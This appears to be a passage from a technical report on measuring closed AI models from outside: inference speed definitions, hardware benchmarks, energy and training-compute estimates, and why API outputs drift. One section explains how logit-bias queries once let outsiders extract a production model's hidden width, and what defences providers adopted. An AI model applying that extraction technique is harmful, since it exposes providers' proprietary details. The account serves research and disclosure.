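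The choice of definition can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second service waits only one second but then produces 60 tokens per second. It is slower than the first service on the old definition, at 60 tokens per second against 100. On the new one it is faster for a 1,000-token answer, at 57 tokens per second against 50, because it finishes in 17.7 seconds rather than 20. The first service is faster on the new definition only for answers longer than 1,350 tokens.

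SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, which describes a benchmark run by a semiconductor research firm, gives both measures and keeps them apart by name. "Interactivity" excludes the wait, and "E2E Normalized Interactivity" includes it. The second is approximately

1 / (time between tokens + time to first token / number of output tokens)

For the first service in the example, this is 1 / (0.01 + 10/1,000), or 50 tokens per second. With a 10,000-token answer it would be about 91, because the wait is spread over more tokens.

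Reasoning models complicate this because Artificial Analysis counts reasoning tokens as output even if the provider hides them. If the first service had produced 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens during its ten-second wait, its total would be 2,000 tokens in 20 seconds, and its speed would be back at 100 tokens per second. Time spent in a queue therefore lowers the headline speed, but time spent reasoning does not. The company also publishes the time to first answer token, which is ten seconds in both cases.

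Counting hidden tokens means relying on the provider's own count. Before version 3, Artificial Analysis counted every model's tokens with the same OpenAI software, which could not count text that the provider withheld. The new figures, based on providers' counts, are harder to compare across models because providers split text into tokens differently. If two services deliver the same page of text in ten seconds, and one provider counts 1,000 tokens and the other 1,300, their published speeds will be 100 and 130 tokens per second.

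A provider that recognized the test traffic could send it to faster or less busy machines. Artificial Analysis's terms forbid providers to identify its requests and treat them differently, reserve hardware for them, process them in unusually small batches, or serve them a different version of the model. Providers may use any feature that is open to all customers under the same conditions.

To check, the company also sends identical requests from anonymous accounts and investigates any material difference in the results. It may remove a provider that breaks the rules or say publicly what the provider did. The anonymous requests should reveal a provider that favours a known account. They are less likely to reveal one that recognizes the prompts, because the anonymous accounts send the same prompts.

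Providers can also gain speed through honest methods that reduce quality, such as quantizing the weights (storing them with fewer bits). Artificial Analysis found in its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) that 24 of 103 endpoints for open-weight models were significantly less accurate than copies it ran itself.

### Running models on published hardware

Most of these problems disappear if the evaluator controls the hardware. InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark, runs models on named chips from Nvidia, AMD and other companies. For each result, a public script fixes the software version, the number of bits per weight and how the chips share the work. SemiAnalysis also publishes the logs, so anyone with the same chips can repeat the test. In a later article, SemiAnalysis says it checks accuracy for every result and mainly uses software that customers also use, instead of versions tuned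 for the test.

SemiAnalysis also controls the requests. One InferenceX workload, AgentX, copies the structure of recorded coding sessions, including the length of each input and output and the pauses between turns, but fills them with synthetic text. SemiAnalysis makes the server generate exactly the recorded number of tokens, even if the model would have stopped earlier. It also puts a unique marker at the start of each conversation, so that the server can reuse stored results within a conversation but not between conversations. An evaluator using a closed API can add such a marker, but can usually only set a maximum length for an answer, not an exact one.

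Running a model this way requires its weights. The InferenceX list includes versions of DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, GLM and Llama, but no Claude or Gemini model. The only OpenAI model on the list is gpt-oss-120b, which has open weights, although SemiAnalysis also tests OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño.

MLPerf is an older family of benchmarks from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with over 125 members. Companies submit their own results, which MLCommons puts through peer review. One part, MLPerf Inference, has a "Closed division", a name unrelated to closed models. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that everyone in that division must use the same model as the reference version, so that differences in speed come from the hardware and software. This is almost the reverse of idealized runtime, which compares different models on the same chips.

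Submission to MLPerf is voluntary, so the results have gaps. In the round that MLCommons published in April 2026, only Nvidia submitted results for every model, according to Tae Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Google did not enter its current chip, and AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes that round's results as only partly comparable, because the chipmakers chose different models, test conditions and numbers of chips.

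Software updates can quickly change the results even when the chips stay the same. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), Nvidia's software improvements alone raised performance by up to 1.6 times between the April and September rounds. A published speed therefore needs a software version and a date as well as the name of a chip.

MLCommons has since built a benchmark that could in principle include closed models. MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons (2026) introduced in March, needs only the web address of a service, so it can time either a company's own machines or a cloud provider's. But each result also comes with a description of the hardware and software behind the service, which only the provider could supply for a closed model. The models MLCommons named in its March demonstration were all open-weight, as were the three in version 1.0, published in November: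 Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

MLPerf Endpoints also shows how much speed depends on load when the hardware is known. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 platform. With five requests at a time, each user got 160.9 tokens per second. With 1,536 requests at a time, the platform produced 61 times as many tokens in total, but each user got only 31.9 per second. To judge how fast a closed model is, an evaluator would therefore need to know how many requests the provider runs at a time on each machine, as well as which chips it uses.

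For this reason, MLCommons publishes a curve of results at different loads instead of a single speed. It draws the curve in steps because a smooth line between the measured points could include combinations of speed and capacity that nobody had achieved.

Readers of such a curve still have to choose a point on it, such as a minimum speed for each user. Nvidia (2026) compared two of its systems on Kimi K3, requiring an average of at least 50 tokens per second for each user. The newer Vera Rubin system produced 41,414 tokens per second in total on 101 kilowatts, and the older GB300 system produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts. The newer system produced 11 times as many tokens per second per kilowatt, although MLCommons had not yet verified its results. A different minimum speed would change how many users each system could serve and could change the ratio considerably.

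### Choosing a measurement

Timing the service is the right approach for a customer, and published rankings such as those of Artificial Analysis are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. The customer's prompts, location and service tier may differ from those used in the tests, so the final candidates are worth timing directly.

Tokens per second also doesn't show how long a customer will wait for a long task to finish. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured one model at about 91 tokens per second on tasks that used tools. The model produced about 139,000 output tokens per task, which takes about 25 minutes at that speed. The tools accounted for only about 12% of the total time. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* now includes time per task, calculated by dividing output tokens by output speed.

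Idealized runtime is more useful to people who design models. They know their own architecture and can measure its speed with an untrained copy, so they can time a design before training it. Counting operations is a poor substitute for timing. Narayanan and colleagues found that the open-weight model YaLM needed fewer operations than BLOOM but sometimes cost more to run, even though it used half as many chips. They attribute this at least partly to BLOOM's developers having searched more thoroughly for a fast design.

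Scientists usually need results that other people can reproduce, which favours open-weight models on published hardware. For a closed model, they can report how long a named endpoint took to respond, with the dates, location, service tier, load and token counts. These measurements describe the service on those dates. To show that a particular design makes models slower, scientists would have to test it on models whose design is known, and then argue separately that the closed model is built the same way.

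## Can hardware, model size and energy use be worked out from outside?

Providers rarely publish how much electricity a request uses, how many weights a closed model has or how much computation went into training it. Outsiders estimate all three from speeds, prices and test scores, together with assumptions about the provider's system. Changing one of those assumptions can alter an estimate more than any error in the measurements.

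### Energy per request

Energy is power multiplied by time, so the energy for one request is roughly:

response time × power drawn by the server ÷ number of requests sharing it × data-centre overhead

The overhead, which accounts for things like cooling, is the building's total electricity use divided by that of its computers. An outside evaluator can measure the response time but has to assume which server is used and how many requests are in a batch.

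Suppose a request takes ten seconds, and the evaluator guesses that it ran on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Such a server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips account for 5.6 and everything else for 4.6. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimate that the chips draw 40–55% of their maximum power with four requests in a batch and 55–70% with 16, while the other parts run at half power. With the middle of each range and an overhead of 1.12, the figure for Microsoft's data centres, the results are:

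- Four requests at once: the server draws 4.96 kilowatts, or 1.24 per request, and the request uses 3.9 watt-hours.
- Sixteen requests at once: the server draws 5.8 kilowatts, or 0.36 per request, and the request uses 1.1 watt-hours.

Handling four times as many requests takes 17% more power, so energy per request falls by about 70%, but the evaluator measures a ten-second response in both cases.

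Jegham and colleagues made estimates of this kind for 30 models, using speeds published by Artificial Analysis. They assumed eight requests in a batch because most services started answering within a second, which earlier studies associated with batches of 4 to 16. Large providers may well use bigger batches. In the MLPerf Endpoints result described earlier, Nvidia's 72-chip platform handled about 170 requests at once for every eight chips. Those chips are much newer than the H100, but if the H100 server in the example could handle even 64 requests in the same ten seconds, each request would use at most 0.5 watt-hours.

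Jegham and colleagues also assumed the number of chips, assigning eight to closed flagship models, four to OpenAI's "mini" models and two to GPT-4.1 nano. For a long prompt (10,000 tokens in and 1,500 out), they estimated 39 watt-hours for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 0.45 for GPT-4.1 nano, a ratio of 86. The assumptions about chips and their power account for a factor of about 3.4, and the remaining factor of 25 comes from o3's longer response time, so it is fairly safe to conclude that o3 used much more energy.

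Smaller differences are less reliable. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a short GPT-4o request, with 100 tokens in and 300 out, uses 0.42 ± 0.13 watt-hours. That margin does not include uncertainty about the batch size. In their sensitivity analysis, the estimate would be about 0.77 watt-hours with batches of four and 0.24 with batches of 16.

Jegham and colleagues' results for Meta's open-weight models show how far the method can go wrong. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of weights, and the study assumed the same hardware for both. Yet it estimated that a short request uses 1.10 watt-hours on Llama 3.1 and 0.25 on Llama 3.3, because the services used for timing ran at different speeds. Increasing the batch size usually slows each response, which raises the estimate even though the energy per request has fallen.

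### Inferring the hardware

Jegham and colleagues also tried to work out which chips some closed models ran on. GPT-4o mini generated tokens 60% more slowly than GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and 27% more slowly through Microsoft Azure. Since a smaller model should be faster on the same chips, they concluded that OpenAI was probably running GPT-4o mini on older A100s and Azure was running it on H100s.

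For longer answers, the difference in estimated energy use between the two services was statistically significant whether OpenAI was assumed to use A100s or H100s. The test therefore confirms that the services performed differently, but it does not identify which chips OpenAI used.

Larger batches at OpenAI could also explain the slow responses. If so, GPT-4o mini might use less energy than GPT-4o, rather than the 18% more that Jegham and colleagues estimated for long prompts. They concluded that older hardware outweighed the benefit of a smaller model, which is plausible but depends on their guess about the chips.

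### Energy figures from providers

Google can measure its models' energy use directly, while outsiders have to rely on assumptions. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power drawn by the machines behind the Gemini app and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory (0.06), idle machines kept ready for busy periods (0.02) and data-centre overhead (0.02).

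Google also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours, which counts only the AI chips in the most efficient 10% of its data centres. Published figures can therefore differ by a factor of 2.4 just because of what they include, even with complete access to the system.

Elsworth and colleagues list several earlier figures for other services, including a 2023 estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries, a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, and a number that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in a June 2025 blog post.

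| Request | Watt-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 prompt (de Vries) | About 3 | Assumed hardware, size and prompt length |
| Typical ChatGPT prompt (Epoch AI) | About 0.3 | Assumed H100 chips and about 100 billion weights in use |
| Short GPT-4o prompt | 0.42 | API speed, with assumed hardware and batch size |
| Average ChatGPT prompt (Altman) | 0.34 | Company statement without a method |
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 | Measurement by Google |

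The three 2025 figures for ChatGPT are close to one another, but this is only weak support for the outside estimates because Altman did not explain what his figure included. The Gemini figure is for a different service. It is also a median, so it barely reflects the small share of prompts that use far more energy than the rest, and multiplying it by the number of prompts would probably understate Google's total.

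Estimates also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through improvements to the models. This implies about 8 watt-hours per prompt in May 2024, a figure that would have been 33 times too high a year later.

Energy use also depends on the task. In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the energy a chip uses to process a request. They tested it on 13 open-weight models running on H100s and found an average error of 12%. By this formula, a request from an AI agent, which typically has a very long prompt, uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Reusing stored results for repeated text reduces this to 4.8 times. The 2025 chat figures are therefore a poor guide to the energy use of agents.

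The formula needs the model's width, number of layers and details of its attention mechanism, which developers of closed models often withhold. The method in *Breaking the ICE* needs less information, but it still requires the number of weights and assumes that the server handles one request at a time. Its energy estimates were off by about 15% on average for open-weight models. The error would probably be larger for a closed model whose size the evaluator has to guess.

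### Model size

For a time, outsiders could precisely measure one dimension of some closed models, their width, from token probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson et al., 2024) showed how to do this.

The width, h, is how many numbers the model uses to represent its internal state at each token. In the last step, the model multiplies these h numbers by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It may compute 100,000 scores from only a few thousand numbers, so the scores cannot vary independently.

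In a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens, each token's score is ax + by, where a and b are fixed for that token and x and y depend on the prompt. Two prompts give two lists of five scores. Unless one list is a multiple of the other, the scores for any third prompt will be a weighted sum of the two. In a real model of width h, any further list will be a weighted sum of the first h independent lists, so someone who collects enough lists can find h by counting how many are independent.

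APIs returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but some also let users raise the score of any token, a feature called logit bias. A user could raise different tokens in turn to make their probabilities visible, then reconstruct the full list. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the attack, and OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the probabilities it returned. Finlayson and colleagues noted that the more effective defences either interfere with legitimate uses of logit bias or require an expensive change to the model's architecture.

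Even an exact width does not determine a model's size. A standard transformer with l layers and width h has about 12lh² weights, not counting its vocabulary tables. For OpenAI's davinci, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, that is 174 billion. A model of the same width with 48 layers would have 87 billion. The formula also fails for mixture-of-experts models, which have many groups of weights and use only some of them for each token. Their total number of weights may be many times the number in use, called the active weights.

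Speed gives only a loose upper limit on the number of active weights. Suppose a service generates 50 tokens per second for each user, or one every 20 milliseconds. Eight A100s can read about 320 gigabytes in that time, enough for 160 billion weights at two bytes each or 640 billion at half a byte. A single A100 could read only 20 billion two-byte weights. If speculative decoding yields 2.5 tokens per pass, each of these limits is 2.5 times higher. The limit could therefore be anywhere from 20 billion to 1.6 trillion, and the actual number could be far lower if the software is slow or the batches are large.

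Using prices adds uncertainty about the provider's profit margin and how fully it uses its chips. Price also doesn't depend only on model size, since OpenAI's Batch tier is half price. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) says that estimates based on the economics of running a model are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

A comment by Vladimir Nesov on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, shows that the same price can fit different estimates of a model's size. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active weights, but he lowered this to about 450 billion after Anthropic disclosed that it had used less training computation than he expected. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so to keep the profit margin realistic at the same price, he also had to assume that Anthropic used its chips less efficiently.

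Li instead tried to estimate model size from how well models recall facts. An obscure fact is hard to work out by reasoning, so a model usually has to store it in its weights, and larger models can store more. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, removed the ambiguous ones, and tested 201 models on the remaining 1,311. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights explained 67% of the variation in scores (R²), compared with 41% for the number of active weights.

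This is more direct than using speed or price, because the provider's chips and batches should have little effect on which facts a model knows. But a third of the variation remains unexplained, and a model may know more obscure facts because its developer trained it on more text that contained them. Models may also refuse questions they could answer, which Li found can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge. Li therefore gives ranges for closed models and treats the results for those with heavy safety training as lower bounds.

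### Training computation

Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions or multiplications. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind its database of AI models, gives two main ways to calculate the total:

- Count the operations. For a standard language model, the total is about 6 × weights × training tokens. Mixture-of-experts models need only the active weights in this formula.
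- Multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, typically 30–50%.

OpenAI reported that training its 2020 image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. If each chip averaged 30% of its peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, the training used about 8.1 × 10^21 floating-point operations.

Developers of closed models often disclose too little for Epoch AI's first two methods of estimating training computation. The third method fits a curve to the benchmark scores of models whose training computation is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much computation would produce the closed model's score.

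The database gives each entry a confidence level, meant as a 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch AI rates its figure for GPT-4 as speculative because it inferred the hardware and training time from second-hand reports.

Anthropic has given outsiders a rare chance to check such estimates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure covers both the initial training on text and reinforcement learning, the later stage that improves skills such as coding and reasoning.

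Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before. It told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025).

Nesov guessed 3 × 10^26 for Opus 4. If the real figure was below 10^26, his guess was too high by at least a factor of three. A threefold error would still be within Epoch AI's "likely" range. But Anthropic did not give figures for individual models, and its statement does not rule out that the largest ones exceeded 10^26.

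More importantly, the errors may mostly be overestimates, and averaging more benchmarks would not remove that bias. The benchmark method assumes that a closed model was trained about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. If a developer finds better training methods, its models score higher for the same computation, and the curve overestimates how much computation was used. Epoch AI tries to limit this by choosing reference models of similar efficiency, but outsiders cannot observe the efficiency of a new closed model.

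A model's scores can rise without better initial training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic's own data on Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because, according to the article, reinforcement learning had improved the later versions. Reinforcement learning also uses computation, but a curve fitted to older models would not show how much.

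Spending and past trends are no better guides. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilization and an assumed $2 an hour, a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Most of the money must have gone to other things, such as experiments and serving customers.

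Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training computation about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5 did not follow this pattern. The estimate is quite uncertain because it relies on press projections of OpenAI's spending.

Kaplan's statement does not show that outsiders overestimate every company's models by the same amount. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data. If he is right, estimates for other developers may be less inflated. Estimates for open-weight models should not be inflated for this reason if their developers publish the number of weights and training tokens.

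The bias matters for forecasts and regulation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. If the estimates behind this count are too high, the count probably is too. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53, an AI safety bill, and since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25. A closed model that outsiders put at 5 × 10^25, give or take a factor of ten, could be anywhere from below both thresholds to above both. A regulator would need the developer's records to know which rules apply.

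## Does the model behind an API stay the same?

Someone who sends the same question to the same endpoint a month later, under the same model name, may get a different answer. There are four possible causes:

- A new model: the provider now runs a newer version under the old name.
- A change in the surrounding system: the weights are the same, but the provider has altered something else, such as the system prompt, a filter or the default amount of reasoning.
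- A serving fault: the provider's machines are computing some answers wrongly.
- Chance: nothing has changed, and the answers would have varied anyway.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release that March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider says it will not change. OpenAI offered both snapshots of each model through its API, so researchers could send the same prompts to each.

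One task was to determine whether a number is prime by reasoning step by step. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 got 97.6% of 500 numbers right in March and 2.4% in June. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought these figures to a wide audience.

Another task used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against tests. The prompt asked for code only, and Chen and colleagues submitted the output unedited. The share of GPT-4's answers that LeetCode accepted fell from 52% to 10%.

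Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. (This is Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, not the Narayanan who derived the runtime formula.) Without testing any of the numbers, a model can score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime".

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 500 composite numbers instead of primes. The March GPT-4 almost always guessed that the numbers were prime, while the June version almost always guessed composite. GPT-3.5 switched from guessing composite to guessing prime. Even when a model wrote out its steps, it typically listed the divisors to check and then gave an answer without checking them.

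The code result changed because the June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks that make code display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study did not show a loss of capability. A model gets most of its capabilities from its long and expensive initial training. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, so developers do it regularly. It can change how a model responds to a particular prompt without removing an ability.

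Chen and colleagues then revised their study by adding 500 composite numbers. Between the March and June versions, GPT-4's accuracy on the expanded set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite, which supports the point about default answers.

About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range in the study, are even or end in five. A program that checked only the last digit, and called everything else prime, would score about 84%, the same as the March version. This method would not have worked on Narayanan and Kapoor's set, which excluded numbers with any factor below 30. The March version may have handled the easy cases better than the June one, but its score is no evidence that it could test whether a number is prime.

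The revised study also reported code results with the extra formatting removed. On that measure, GPT-4 improved from 52% in March to 70% in June.

The revised study added a task whose results are harder to explain by default answers. The task asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because it becomes 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 becomes 1 + 0 = 1.

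GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and its average answer shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. The June version did not follow the instruction to work step by step. Without that instruction, the March version had scored only 27.0%, so most of its accuracy evidently came from writing out the steps. An evaluator can reasonably call this a drop in performance, but it could come from a change in when the model writes out its reasoning, without any loss of arithmetic ability.

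Chen and colleagues showed that the two versions responded very differently to the same prompts, and Narayanan and Kapoor showed that the prime-number result was not evidence of a loss of ability. Neither group found evidence for some users' suspicion that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money.

Either way, a company that feeds a model's output into other software may have problems. When Chen and colleagues asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, GPT-4 followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalized the word. Changes in format can also help. GPT-4's score in a program that answers questions by searching Wikipedia rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the program often could not read the March version's output.

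Chen and colleagues knew which version they were testing, but users often don't, because a provider can also offer an undated name and point it at newer versions over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same undated name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests. A model update is an obvious possible explanation, but a change in the surrounding system could have had the same effect.

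### Changes around the model

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse in March and April 2026 while the models behind it stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits were making the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
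- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn instead of once, so Claude lost track of why it had done things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

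Anthropic had tested the word limits for several weeks and found no problem. It later ran broader tests, removing lines of the system prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The three changes did not affect the API, so a researcher who tested Opus 4.6 directly through it that April could have correctly reported no change, even though Claude Code users were right to complain about the same model.

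The effort setting also shows how a provider can trade accuracy for speed without changing the weights. An evaluator who timed Claude Code before and after 4 March would have seen it get faster, and might have attributed the change to better hardware.

### Faults in serving

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces an earlier set of complaints to three faults on the company's servers that degraded Claude's answers at partly overlapping times in August and September 2025.

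The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer input limit. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines increased that share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

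The other two faults involved Google's TPU chips. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Nvidia's chips and Amazon's Trainium chips, and each type needs its own optimizations. In one fault, a wrong setting on TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third fault was harder to find. To choose a token, Claude's software first narrows the options to the most probable ones. Anthropic used an approximate method for this on TPUs to save time. A bug in the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token.

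An older workaround had been hiding the bug. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, whether the bug appeared depended on details such as batch size, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

The share of requests affected by the routing fault also depended on where customers bought access. It was at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two evaluators could have tested the same model on the same day and found different quality because they had bought access from different companies.

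Anthropic says it aims to give customers the same quality on every type of chip. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility of using three platforms was worth the drawbacks for development speed and customers.

Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss faults like these, and Anthropic's own benchmarks did. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about eight questions in a 1,000-question test, so the score would fall by less than a point even if the fault made the model get all eight wrong. At the 16% peak, it would affect about 160 questions. If a quarter of those answers went from right to wrong, the score would fall by four points, but an evaluator who repeated the test a week later might not see any drop.

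Evaluators may also learn about a fault only after publishing their results. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gave the fault's dates. Anyone who had published Sonnet 4 results from August would then have had to decide whether to rerun the tests.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. This is a claim about deliberate policy, but load can change a model's answers even when every machine is working properly.

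### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and some other models vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

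A language model's calculations contain a huge number of such sums. When a chip is processing many requests at once, each of its processing units can compute whole sums. With few requests, this would leave some units idle, so the software may split each sum among several units and add the partial results at the end. This changes the order of addition and can slightly change the totals. The number of requests processed together, called the batch size, varies with the load on the service, so the same prompt can produce different totals at different times.

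The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally probable. Everything after that token can change too.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

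The lab then rewrote the key operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This shows that changes in batch size caused the variation in this system, rather than parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, which is the more common explanation.

The fix slows the software somewhat. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the same approach became part of SGLang, another program for running language models.

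People who run open-weight models can get repeatable answers, though a different chip or software version may change them. Customers of a closed model depend on the provider for repeatability, and until the provider offers it, one run at temperature zero is only one sample of the answers the model might give.

Answers with different wording can still get the same score. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace, for example, are correct. Scores are more likely to change when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer, because an early difference can lead to a different conclusion.

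### Snapshots, retirement and withdrawal

Using a snapshot avoids getting a new model under an old name, provided that the company keeps its promise not to change the snapshot. The system prompt in a product such as Claude Code can still change, routing faults can still occur, and the batch size can still vary.

Snapshots also don't last, which is part of what Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, and they could test their 500 composite numbers only because both versions of GPT-4 were still available. Once a provider retires a snapshot, nobody outside the company can ask it new questions. Researchers can still check old claims against saved answers, if someone has published them. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and the models' responses, but the saved answers about primes couldn't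 have shown how GPT-4 handled composites.

Governments can also take a model away, and with less warning. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. It did so to comply with a Trump administration directive to prevent foreign nationals from using them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

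An evaluator halfway through a study when the models were withdrawn on 12 June would have lost almost three weeks. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reported that the models came back with a new classifier, a filter meant to block attempts to exploit them. If a model refused more cybersecurity questions in July than in early June, the new filter could be the reason. Pooling results from before and after the withdrawal would mix two systems that share a name.

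### How many runs separate drift from chance?

Suppose a model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten in March and eight times out of ten in June. This is very weak evidence that the model changed, because a model that is always 90% likely to be right will get eight or fewer right out of ten about 26% of the time.

To find out how many runs would be enough, let p be the true chance of a correct answer on the first date and q the chance on the second. The number of runs needed on each date is approximately

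7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

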